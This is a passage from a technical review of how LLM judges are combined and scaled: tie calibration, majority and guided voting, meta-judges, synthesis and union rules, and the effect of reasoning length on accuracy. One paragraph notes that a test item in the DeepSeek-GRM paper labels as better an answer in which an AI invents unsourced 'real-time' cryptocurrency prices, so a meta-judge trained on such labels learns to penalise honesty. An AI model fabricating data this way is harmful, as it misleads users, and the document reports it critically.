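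Majority voting did badly because it returned the wrong number of ties. It returned ties on about 6% of the factuality pairs, where 53.3% of the labels were ties, and on about 49% of the Chinese-to-English translations, where 18.3% were. The prompts may account for some of this. The translation prompt made "same" the default verdict unless one translation was clearly and significantly better, whereas the RewardBench 2 prompt reserved it for answers that were equally good or bad. The labels also matter because two rejected answers can differ in quality, but a judge that prefers the less bad one is wrong by the benchmark's definition. Calibration therefore partly fits the rule to a particular benchmark's definition of a tie.

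A judge that always answered "same" would score 53.3% on the factuality pairs. That is higher than majority voting scored with either number of votes, and only 3.3 points below the calibrated rule with twelve votes. On the other RewardBench 2 tasks, the calibrated rule beat always answering "same" by at least 10 points.

In this comparison, the calibrated rule also uses labels that majority voting does not. One of the paper's baselines included the same labelled items in the prompt as examples, but no baseline was a majority vote with a tie threshold fitted to those labels. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage comes from the Davidson model itself and how much from simply correcting the tie rate.

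Calibration requires few labels. On the English-to-German and mathematics pairs, the error fell sharply as the calibration set grew from 20 to about 60–80 items, and hardly changed beyond 100. Parameters fitted on Chinese-to-English pairs worked well on English-to-German pairs, but the reverse usually made results worse, and parameters rarely carried over between translation and RewardBench 2. A developer who changes the task would need to label a new calibration set.

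For the Chinese-to-English pairs, the researchers also compared the judge with each of eight human raters, using the majority of the other seven as the label. The calibrated judge beat four of the raters when it used two votes, five with four votes, six with eight votes and seven with twelve votes. The raters matched the majority of the others only 50% to 61% of the time, so the judge could beat them without being very accurate.

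Weighting each vote by the token probabilities of the text behind it beat a plain majority on only one of the eight tasks at twelve votes. Dadkhahi and colleagues observed that once a judge has written its reasoning, the verdict is almost certain, and that the probabilities of different chains vary little. This fits the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured. For judges that reason first, most of the useful information is in how the verdicts differ between calls.

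### Averaging across different judges

The mean score can also fall behind when the scores come from several judges. *AGORA* (2026) compared it with three rules that estimate each judge's reliability, using translations from WMT22. The mean was right on 61.9% of pairs, compared with 64.4% to 64.7% for those rules. On Kendall's τ_b, which measures ranking agreement and adjusts for ties, the mean scored 0.3418 and the best rule 0.3419. The mean likely does worse on pairwise accuracy because averaged whole-number scores often tie, and that measure gives no credit for ties.

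Rules that estimate judges' reliability need enough data to fit their parameters. The Dawid–Skene method estimates how often each judge gives each score for each possible true score. With five judges and five score levels, it has 125 parameters, while the rule proposed in *AGORA* has 25. On a set of rated summaries, 25% of the cells in the Dawid–Skene tables of these rates had fewer than five observations with the full set, and 86% did with only 50 items. With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene method lost its accuracy advantage, but the *AGORA* rule kept its advantage.

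## Models that select or combine sampled judgments

All the rules so far work from a judge's verdicts, scores or probabilities and ignore the reasoning behind them. A meta-judge reads that reasoning too. In the terms of *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, a judge evaluates a model's output and a meta-judge evaluates the judge's evaluation. Given k sampled judgments of one item, a meta-judge can work in three ways:

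- A selecting meta-judge scores each judgment, and the verdict of the top-scoring one becomes final.
- A filtering meta-judge also scores each judgment, but it only discards the worst ones, and the rest vote.
- A synthesising meta-judge reads all the judgments together and writes a new verdict, which can differ from every one of them.

### When reading the reasoning beats a vote

Suppose a filter lets through a share a of the right judgments and a share b of the wrong ones. If single judgments on an item are right with probability q, the share of right judgments among those that pass is

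q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b).

Suppose a fraction q of sampled judgments are right, and a filter keeps a fraction a of the right judgments and a fraction b of the wrong ones. Most of the kept judgments are right whenever q is above b / (a + b). In a plain vote, a = b, so q must be above one half. A filter that keeps 80% of right judgments and 40% of wrong ones lowers this threshold to one third.

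The judge from earlier is always right on half its items and has q = 0.40 on the other half, so adding plain votes lowers its accuracy toward 50%. After this filter, 57% of the judgments on the harder half are right, so adding votes raises its accuracy toward 100%. On an item with q = 0.10, the majority still tends toward the wrong verdict unless right judgments pass the filter more than nine times as often as wrong ones.

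A meta-judge therefore beats a large vote only if it can recognise a sound rationale when most are unsound. If most judgments are right, a large vote already gets the item right, so a meta-judge can't improve on it and may do worse. Only a synthesising meta-judge can get an item right when none of the sampled judgments is. The pass rates probably also get worse on hard items, since a mistake that most samples make is likely to look convincing.

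Researchers tried this on answers before they tried it on judgments. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) weighted each sampled answer by a trained verifier's estimate that its reasoning was right. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports a much larger test, with 81,390 pools of eight candidate answers. A single random candidate was right 42.5% of the time and a majority vote 63.8%. Weighting the votes by a judge's ranking of the candidates raised accuracy to about 70.9%, because the ranking let outnumbered right answers win. On easier questions, where most candidates were right, voting did better than the judge's top pick 17.6% of the time and worse 8.7% of the time.

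### How DeepSeek-GRM works

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, applied the idea to judgments. Their judge is DeepSeek-GRM, where GRM stands for generative reward model, meaning a judge that writes text from which software extracts the scores. The main version has 27 billion parameters and starts from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model. It judges in three steps:

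1. It reads a question and the candidate answers, then writes "principles", which are criteria for that question with a weight for each.
2. It writes a critique of the answers against those principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers repeat this k times at temperature 0.5, shuffling the answers each time, and add up each answer's scores. The highest total wins, and chance settles ties.

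Because chance settles ties, the gains are free of the tie effect that inflated Lail's.

Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on sampled judgments, after removing those that did not match a label. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise.

The meta-judge is a separate Gemma-2-27B model that returns only a number. It reads the question, the answers and one judgment's principles and critique, and estimates whether the judgment is right. A judgment counts as right if it scores the best answer strictly above all the others, so a tie counts as wrong. If p is the model's probability that a judgment is right, and y is 1 for right judgments and 0 for wrong ones, training minimises the average of

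−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

In guided voting, the meta-judge scores all k judgments, and only the top half contribute to the totals.

One example in the paper asks for a function that returns a variant of the Fibonacci sequence. When n is odd, the nth term is the sum of the two terms before it and the one after it. The term after it always equals 1 + (n + 1)/2. Answer 2 uses this formula, while answer 1 mistakenly adds an extra n.

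| Judgment | Score for answer 1 | Score for answer 2 | Meta-judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

Judgment 1 called both formulas wrong, and the meta-judge scored it far below the others. But the plain total already favoured answer 2, so the filter would not have changed the verdict in this case.

### What plain and guided voting gained

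The overall score averages accuracy on four tests: RewardBench, RMB, and the two halves of a benchmark called PPE. RMB tests whether a judge prefers helpful and harmless answers. One half of PPE has human preferences between answers, and the other has right and wrong answers to questions whose answers a program can check. The comparison judge is also based on Gemma-2-27B and received the same training, but it picks the better answer without scoring, and a majority vote combines its repeated verdicts.

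| Method | One call, temperature 0 | One sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison judge, majority vote | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM, summed scores | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, guided voting | | | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Plain voting over 32 samples raised DeepSeek-GRM's score from 67.9 to 71.0, but the 67.9 comes from a single call at temperature 0.5. A single call at temperature 0 scored 69.9, so almost two thirds of the gain only makes up for the loss from random sampling, and voting beat the temperature 0 call by 1.1 points. For the comparison judge, voting over eight samples scored 0.6 points higher than one sample but still lower than a single call at temperature 0.

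The principles raised the judge's scores overall more than they increased the gain from voting. Without them, the judge scored 67.5 at temperature 0 and 68.0 with eight votes, about 2.5 points lower in both cases.

Guided voting with 8 samples scored a point higher than plain voting with 32. Liu and colleagues describe the meta-judge as effective on each benchmark, but with 8 samples it lowered the RMB score from 69.5 to 68.8.

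### How many judgments to keep

Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 judgments the meta-judge kept. The last row of the table shows a conventional reward model built on the same base model. It gives each answer a number without writing anything.

| Method | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, checkable | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 32 (plain voting) | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
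| Keep 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Keep 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Keep 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Conventional reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |

Selecting a single judgment with the meta-judge gained only 0.5 points over the plain vote. Filtering the judgments down to 8 or 16 and adding up their scores gained 1.7 or 1.8 points, with little difference between the two sizes. The meta-judge was evidently better at discarding bad judgments than at finding the best one. A selected result depends on one noisy judgment and the meta-judge's noisy estimate of it, while adding up 8 or 16 scores averages out much of the noise from both.

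Selecting was the best of the four settings on checkable questions, but on RMB it was 4.5 points worse than plain voting. As the meta-judge keeps fewer judgments, the scores on both halves of PPE and on RMB move towards those of the conventional reward model. This is probably because the meta-judge sees the answers as well as the critique, so it can judge the answers itself. Some of the gain from guided voting may therefore come from adding a second judge of a different design rather than from recognising good reasoning. Hiding the critiques from the meta-judge could separate the two effects, but the paper does not include this test.

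### Writing a new verdict from several judgments

A judge can also read its own samples and write a combined verdict. Wang, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Jury* (2026) on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to hard mathematics competition problems. The solutions have roughly 1,860 steps, of which people had marked about 780 as wrong. The score is again 2ab / (a + b), but here a is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags and b is the share of sound steps that it does not flag.

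GPT-OSS-120B judged every solution three times, and the single runs scored between 67.3 and 69.3. A fourth call to the same model received the solution and all three lists of alleged errors. The researchers instructed it to check each claim, merge duplicates and add any missed errors. Their prompt includes the warning "Head-count is not evidence; only the trace is." The combined verdict scored 80.3. In a version that used more computation, the three judges discussed their findings under a moderator that could not see the solution, and the score rose to 82.3.

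Part of this gain comes from how the main score works. A single run flags just over half of the wrong steps but rarely flags a sound one, and the formula penalises that imbalance heavily. The discussion gained 14 points over a single run on the main score, but about 6.5 points in accuracy per step.

A much simpler rule, the union, achieves most of the improvement by flagging a step if any run flagged it. With three runs, the union caught 74.1% of the wrong steps, and about 81% of its flags were correct, giving a score of about 80. The synthesising call added almost nothing to that. Wang and colleagues found the same when the judges were different models.

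| Panel | Best single judge | Majority vote | Union | Synthesising call | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2 | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

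The synthesising call beat the union by 1.7 points on the first panel and trailed it by 0.1 to 0.7 on the others. These differences are smaller than the margin of error of about three points on each panel verdict by synthesis or discussion. Majority voting did worse than the best single judge on every panel, because the judges seldom flagged the same step. When judges mostly err by missing things, a vote discards correct findings that only one of them made.

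*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), a legal evaluation study, also found that a rule outperformed a model. It tested four ways to combine fine-tuned judges, including a final call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that refined their output. The best method assigned a red label if any judge did and otherwise used the majority label.

The score from synthesis also depends heavily on which model does it. With the same judgments as input, changing the synthesising model moved the score by 6.1 to 6.4 points on the two panels of open models. Changing the moderator of a discussion moved it by 2.6 to 3.7 points.

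### Verification and aggregation in Verdict

*VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) describes a software library for building judges out of several model calls. Its building blocks, called units, include a judge, a verifier that checks another unit's judgment, and a debater. Aggregation units take the mean, median or maximum of the outputs. A developer can chain units, for example by running three judges in parallel, having a verifier check each one, and combining the results.

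That arrangement produced the library's largest reported gain. On ExpertQA, where the judge decides whether a statement in an answer is factual, it reached 79.2% with GPT-4o, while a single GPT-4o judge scored 64.7%. The single-judge score comes from a public leaderboard, so the prompts may differ as well as the number of calls. Kalra and Tang did not test six plain votes from the same model, which would have used about as many calls, so the verifiers' contribution is unknown.

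The other gains are smaller. On XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe requests, a Verdict judge that averaged two judge units scored 96.4% and GPT-4o scored 96.0%, a difference of two requests. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs where one is objectively correct, a judge that used four calls to argue for and against the answers and a fifth to decide scored 63.6%, compared with 56.6% for GPT-4o alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher in Kalra and Tang's table, at 64.3%, although they describe their result as second only to OpenAI's o1 models.

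### What a meta-judge costs

A meta-judge that scores every judgment makes as many calls as the judge, but each call costs less because it writes almost nothing. For example, if a judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token, one judgment costs as much as 4,500 input tokens. A meta-judge with the same token prices reads the same material plus the judgment, 2,500 tokens in all, which adds 56% to the cost. Guided voting with 8 samples would then cost about as much as 12 plain votes, well below the 32 that it outperformed in Liu and colleagues' test.

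A synthesising call reads the item once along with all eight judgments, which comes to 6,000 tokens. If it also writes 500 tokens, it costs about as much as two plain votes. Discussion costs more. For the 200 Hard2Verify solutions, three runs and a synthesising call cost $6.50, while the discussion took about 11 calls per solution and cost $12.35. If the four calls in the cheaper version cost roughly the same, $12.35 would have paid for seven or eight independent runs. Wang and colleagues did not compare the discussion with a union of that many runs, and they leave a test at matched compute to future work. They did compare it with a single call to Opus 4.6, which cost $79.13. The discussion was cheaper because GPT-OSS-120B has a low price per token, even though it used 7.6 times as many tokens.

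The methods also differ in how many labels they need. Voting, unions and synthesising calls need none. The calibrated rule for ties needed several dozen labelled items, and the DeepSeek meta-judge needed far more. Liu and colleagues had filtered 186,000 judgments against labels for the judge's first training stage, and they reused some of this data for the meta-judge, along with new samples from the trained judge.

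Learned combinations can also be much simpler than a language model. *SALUS* (2026), a system that checks database-query benchmarks for errors, trains a small classifier on the verdicts and estimated reliability of several agents. But labels do not guarantee an improvement over a plain majority vote. On 26 tasks, *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) compared a majority vote with learned weights and with picking a single top verifier. The majority vote was more consistent than either, coming first on 8 tasks and second on 9. It did badly on four tasks where the verifiers on average accepted fewer than a third of the good layouts. Majority voting had the same weakness on Hard2Verify.

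A trained meta-judge also learns to favour whatever answers its labels mark as better. In one test item from Liu and colleagues' paper, a user complains that some cryptocurrency prices are out of date. In one answer, the AI admits that it has no live data, and in the other it lists new "real-time" prices without a source. The second answer is labelled as better. A meta-judge trained on such labels would learn to discard judgments that favour the honest answer.

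### Whether a meta-judge inherits the judge's errors

If the judge and the meta-judge are the same model, the meta-judge may repeat the judge's mistakes. Reading the rationale may not help, because a wrong verdict can come with a coherent argument. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, annotators read rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and inferred the verdict from each. When the verdict was wrong, they inferred that verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. A meta-judge that looked for contradictions between rationale and verdict would therefore miss most of these errors. However, the annotators were asked to infer the judge's verdict, so the result does not show how often a careful reader would notice that the argument was unsound.

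A different model may not solve this, since the language models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

In the Hard2Verify results, a meta-judge that read three runs of GPT-OSS-120B scored about 12 points higher than a single run, so a meta-judge from the same model can be useful. But most of the gain came from pooling errors that one run had found and another had missed. All three runs missed the same 25.9% of the wrong steps, compared with about 10% if their misses had been independent. When the judges read each other's arguments and rechecked the solution, the share fell only to 21.4%, so most of the shared misses remained.

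The DeepSeek meta-judge added 1.8 points to the vote over 32 samples, even though it shares its base model with the judge. Its training on labelled judgments may explain why it could correct errors that the votes repeated. Guided voting raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.4% on PPE's instruction-following questions, but only from 49.9% to 50.8% on its coding questions, where guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues read ten of the judge's errors on each benchmark and attributed most of them to answers that were too complex for it, tasks such as counting and matching patterns, and missing expert knowledge. A judge that cannot count the words in an answer will get the count wrong in most samples, so a filter has few sound judgments to keep.

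## How accuracy changes as one judgment gets longer

A judge that miscounts the words in an answer might get the count right if it had room to list them one by one. Longer thinking can therefore raise q, which repeated sampling cannot do. Researchers have found very different effects from changing the length of thinking, partly because they control it in different ways.

### Four ways to control thinking length

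Many models can either answer at once or write a chain of reasoning first, so the simplest way to vary the length of a judgment is to switch reasoning on or off. The switch often changes other things too. In *HireWatch* (2026), a test of whether models follow US employment law, turning reasoning on for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also moved the temperature from 0 to 1, so the effect of reasoning can't be separated from that of temperature.

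An effort setting is a label, such as "low" or "high", that the developer sends with the request, and it doesn't fix how much the model writes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set three OpenAI judges to the same six effort levels. At "low", GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra both wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens per item, but at the highest level Sol wrote about 12,000 and Terra about 18,000. Anyone who compares effort levels therefore needs token counts to check how much each model wrote. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.7, set their own reasoning length and accept no manual budget.

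A token cap stops the judge after a fixed number of tokens. If the cap covers the verdict as well as the reasoning, the judge may run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. Because three Phi-4 models always reason, Laddha and colleagues excluded them from their ten-token test. Researchers can instead close the unfinished reasoning and then ask for the verdict. Either way, the cap sets only a maximum, so it doesn't change the length of judgments that would have ended sooner.

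Forced continuation makes a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" when it tries to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined this with forced stopping and called the pair budget forcing. Budget forcing raised their model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 50% to 57%, but the model was solving problems, not judging solutions.

### Why naturally long judgments look worse

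Without these controls, comparing a judge's long and short judgments from a single run mixes up the effects of length and difficulty, because judges reason longer on hard items. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) let Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, think for up to 4,096 tokens on 231 questions of three difficulty levels.

| Difficulty | Median tokens in finished thoughts | Accuracy with thinking (%) | Accuracy without thinking (%) |
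|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 390 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Standard | 470–510 | 98.6 | 94.4 |
| Hard | 1,744 | 90.1 | 64.9 |

In the first two columns of figures, accuracy falls from 100% to 90% as the thoughts get longer. But thinking raised accuracy by 25 points on the hard questions, so the fall doesn't show that long thinking hurts accuracy. To measure the effect of length, researchers have to run the same items at every setting.

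### A threshold before the gains begin

Li and Wagle did this for a range of caps. They used the 231 public questions from JevBench, a benchmark for decision models such as Jev. Each question describes a situation and offers up to six options. Some ask where to route a customer's request, and about a third are yes-or-no questions about whether something holds, much like checking one rubric line. The benchmark tests decisions in general, not assessments of another model's work, so its results are only indirect evidence about judging.

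The researchers stated each cap in the prompt, cut off any thought that exceeded it, and then read the model's probability for each option. They call this method Thinking Jev.

| Cap (tokens) | Mean tokens used | Thoughts finished, of 231 | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0 | – | 81.4 | 64.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 0 | 81.0 | 63.1 |
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 82.7 | 65.8 |
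| 256 | 255 | 9 | 80.5 | 60.4 |
| 512 | 462 | 104 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| 1,024 | 711 | 133 | 89.2 | 78.4 |
| 2,048 | 1,115 | 162 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| 4,096 | 1,822 | 172 | 94.8 | 90.1 |

Reasoning of up to 256 tokens did not improve accuracy, because the model uses its first tokens to restate the task. The length at which reasoning starts to help therefore depends partly on how the model writes, and a model that began judging sooner might need fewer tokens.

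From 512 tokens on, accuracy rose with every doubling of the cap. The gain at 512 could be chance, since thinking corrected 17 answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, but at 1,024 it corrected 24 and made 6 wrong. Of the 31 extra correct answers at 4,096 tokens, 28 were on hard questions. Accuracy was still rising at that point. In 11 of the 12 remaining errors, the thinking hit the cap, so a higher cap might have helped, although those questions are probably also the hardest. Li and Wagle ran each setting once. They estimate that the longest setting costs 15 times as much per decision as no thinking.

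Wang and colleagues' study is closer to ordinary judging. Their judges read the full record of an agent doing a computer task, with up to hundreds of screenshots and about 145,000 input tokens per task. For each step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. The score is macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, averaged over the four questions. People scored 95.4 on this measure.

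| Effort | Sol, output tokens | Sol, score | Terra, output tokens | Terra, score | Luna, output tokens | Luna, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 74.8 | 1,961 | 77.2 | 1,932 | 71.0 |
| Low | 2,706 | 78.4 | 2,609 | 75.6 | 2,309 | 70.6 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 80.1 | 2,925 | 76.2 | 2,942 | 71.3 |
| High | 4,900 | 81.5 | 4,168 | 77.1 | 6,713 | 72.9 |
| Extra high | 7,072 | 82.0 | 7,192 | 79.3 | 11,736 | 74.5 |
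| Maximum | 12,004 | 82.0 | 18,266 | 80.9 | 18,111 | 75.7 |

The judges write about 2,000 tokens even with no reasoning, because their verdicts cover many steps. Terra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and it beat its no-reasoning score only at extra high effort. Luna, the smallest of the three, also did worse with a little reasoning, but by less than half a point.

Most of the dip comes from the question about progress. Going from no reasoning to low effort lowered all three judges' scores on it, by 4.3 points for Sol, 6.3 for Terra and 7.2 for Luna. Sol's average still rose because its score on whether a subgoal was complete went from 67.8 to 86.8. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that too small an allowance may cut written reasoning short, a problem that doesn't affect a model that doesn't reason in writing.

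Sol produced almost six times as much output at maximum effort as with no reasoning, but the total cost rose by only 32%, from $189 to $250, because most of the cost came from reading the screenshots.

### Where the curve levels off

Sol's score was the same at maximum effort as at extra high, although it wrote 70% more tokens at maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also levelled off when it graded proofs in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026). The judge reads an olympiad problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof, and gives the proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A proof passes if it gets at least 6 points, and accuracy is the share of proofs on which the judge and a human expert agree about whether the proof passes.

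Gemini graded 200 proofs with 84.0% accuracy at both its default setting and high effort. High effort raised its reasoning from about 2,400 to about 10,400 tokens per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, five in each direction. A sample of 200 proofs is too small to rule out a true gain or loss of up to about three points.

On the same task but a different sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. That gain is much larger than the variation between runs, since four runs at the highest effort on Gemini's sample ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. Its accuracy at minimal effort was also low. Based on the pass rates that Grayzel gives for the rest of the benchmark, about 68.5% of the proofs in this sample were failures, so a judge that failed every proof would have scored only 3.5 points lower.

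Grayzel concludes that reasoning effort matters for some models and not for others. But at the lowest effort Grayzel tested, GPT-OSS-120B used almost no reasoning, while Gemini used 2,400 tokens. Gemini may have made its gains below 2,400 tokens. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy may have levelled off somewhere between the two effort levels at which Grayzel reports it.

A little algebra explains why a curve flattens. Suppose a judge is right on a share a of items. Extra thinking turns a share u of its right verdicts wrong and a share v of its wrong verdicts right. The new accuracy is

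a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v,

which is higher than a only if

a < v / (u + v).

Gemini spoiled 5 of 168 right answers and corrected 5 of 32 wrong ones. At those rates, the break-even accuracy, the starting accuracy at which losses and gains cancel out, is 84%, the same as the judge's actual starting accuracy. In Li and Wagle's test, 4,096 tokens of thinking spoiled 4 of 188 right answers and corrected 35 of 43 wrong ones. The break-even accuracy was 97%, far above the starting 81.4%, so accuracy rose. With 256 tokens, the judge spoiled 11 and corrected 9, which put the break-even at 78%, and accuracy fell slightly.

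A more accurate judge has fewer mistakes for reasoning to correct and more right verdicts that reasoning can make wrong. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared judges with reasoning on and off and found less room for improvement in larger models, because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

Longer reasoning cannot fix some errors because they come from how the task is set up. Grayzel's judges could not give 2 to 5 points, although the human experts often did. In 32 of the 45 cases where three cheap judges all passed a proof that the expert had failed, the expert had given it 4 or 5 points. The judges had to round such a proof to 1 or 6, however long they reasoned.

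Accuracy can also stay the same as reasoning gets longer because of how the judges are tested. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) ran ten reasoning models at low and medium effort on 600 answers to very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and lowering the effort changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. However, each judge saw the verified answer, and comparing an answer with a reference may need little reasoning.

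The labels also came partly from the judges. Each of the 60 designs was a combination of model, prompt and effort level, and when at least 90% of the designs agreed on an item, their majority verdict became its label. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 items, so every design was correct on those items by definition, and only the other 171 could show any effect of effort on accuracy.

Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric judges started from medium effort, and their accuracy hardly changed at high effort. Large gains tend to appear when judges start from little or no reasoning. For instance, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) used the same prompt to judge clinical notes with no reasoning and at high effort, and the score rose from 0.546 to 0.669, though the researchers also raised the token cap from 1,024 to 12,000.

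### Ten tokens against 8,192

A short verdict can also be more accurate than a long one. Laddha and colleagues ran 13 of their 16 small judges twice, once answering with one word under a cap of ten tokens and once reasoning step by step under a cap of 8,192 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the judges.

| Test set | Qwen3-4B, quick | Qwen3-4B, long | Phi-4, quick | Phi-4, long |
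|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| GSM-Plus (altered versions of GSM8K questions) | 97.7 | 91.6 | 97.0 | 90.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 93.8 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 83.1 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 83.9 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 76.6 | 79.4 | 79.5 | 79.2 |
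| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 71.4 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 92.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.5 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.5 |

On mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate with quick verdicts, while on general reasoning, 8 of the 13 were more accurate with long ones. Laddha and colleagues attribute this difference to the tasks, since a judge can check a mathematical answer by comparing its number with the reference answer.

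The difference between the prompts is another possible explanation. The quick prompt told the judge to look only at the final answer, which is also all that the labelling program compared. A judge that works through the whole solution may reject it for a faulty step even though the final answer is right, and that would be scored as an error. The study did not test long judgments with the final-answer instruction or quick judgments without it. For the Qwen3 models, the long condition also switched on thinking mode and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.6. Phi-4 ran at 0 in both conditions, so temperature can't explain its drop of almost seven points on GSM-Plus.

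On the last five test sets, Qwen3-4B with long reasoning had almost the same accuracy as Phi-4 with a one-word answer. On HellaSwag, nine results from models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, some using quick judgments and some using long ones, all fall between 79.2% and 79.8%. Judges of such different sizes would be unlikely to score so similarly if their ability set the limit. Wrong labels or mistakes that all the judges share are more likely causes, and a longer judgment would remove neither.

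The researchers tested only two budgets and leave intermediate ones to future work. The 8,192-token budget is a cap, so a judge may have used far fewer tokens. Without tests at intermediate budgets, it is unclear whether accuracy on mathematics falls steadily as reasoning gets longer or drops as soon as the judge starts to reason.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Wang and colleagues' question about whether a subgoal is feasible gives the best example of a decline in a judging task. Sol's score fell from 67.5 with no reasoning to 61.9 at maximum effort, and Terra's fell from 67.4 at medium effort to 62.0 at maximum. The annotators called the subgoal infeasible 15.3% of the time. Sol did so 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so more reasoning moved its rate further from theirs. Perhaps a judge that reasons for longer finds more ways a subgoal might still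 be possible. The comparison is imperfect because feasibility is scored only on steps where the judge named the right subgoal, which Sol did slightly more often at higher effort.

These judges all stopped when they finished or reached a cap, so their results do not show what happens when software forces a judge to continue. Evidence on that comes from problem solving. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) used budget forcing to hold two open models to between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the better model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000, a difference of about half a problem, which is too small to be meaningful. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a loss of about five questions.

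Zhou and colleagues also counted how often answers changed from right to wrong, but the counts are hard to interpret. They describe each count as the total number of changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens. That total can only shrink as the starting budget rises, yet the reported counts grow from 31 to 83.

Their examples do show how a decline can happen. On one counting problem the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 it had rechecked its boundary cases, decided that it had overcounted, and changed the answer to 198. The researchers read 80 cases in which a right answer turned wrong, and in 54 of them the model had explicitly talked itself out of the right answer. A judge that has to keep reasoning after reaching a sound verdict could do the same.

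To check that forcing the model to write longer answers had not caused the drop, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 answers that the model had chosen to make long. Accuracy fell there too, from 54.2% for answers of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But these answers were to different problems, and the longest may have been to the hardest ones. On another set of mathematics problems, graded by difficulty, the model did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and about 7,500 on the hardest. If the same holds for judging, any single length will be too long for some items and too short for others.

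## One long judgment, many short ones or many small questions at equal cost

One very long judgment can cost as much as several shorter ones, or as a set of narrow questions about parts of the same answer.

### Three ways to spend a budget

Sequential compute goes into one chain of reasoning, where each new token can build on everything before it. A developer can allow a longer chain or tell the judge to recheck its verdict. Parallel compute goes into independent chains that each answer the whole question, and a majority vote or another rule combines their answers. Decomposition splits the judgment into smaller questions, each with its own call, such as one per solution step or one per criterion.

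*PRISM* (2026), a paper on solving problems, uses "sequential" and "parallel" in much the same way and describes methods that mix them, such as tree search, as hybrids. Labels differ between papers, though. Kim and colleagues list their calls on separate steps as sequential, but all the calls can run at the same time because each one receives the earlier steps of the solution, not the judge's verdicts on them.

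If a yes-or-no judge is usually wrong about an item, extra votes won't help, because they don't change q, the chance that a single call is right. Only a longer chain of reasoning or a narrower question might help.

### A worked example

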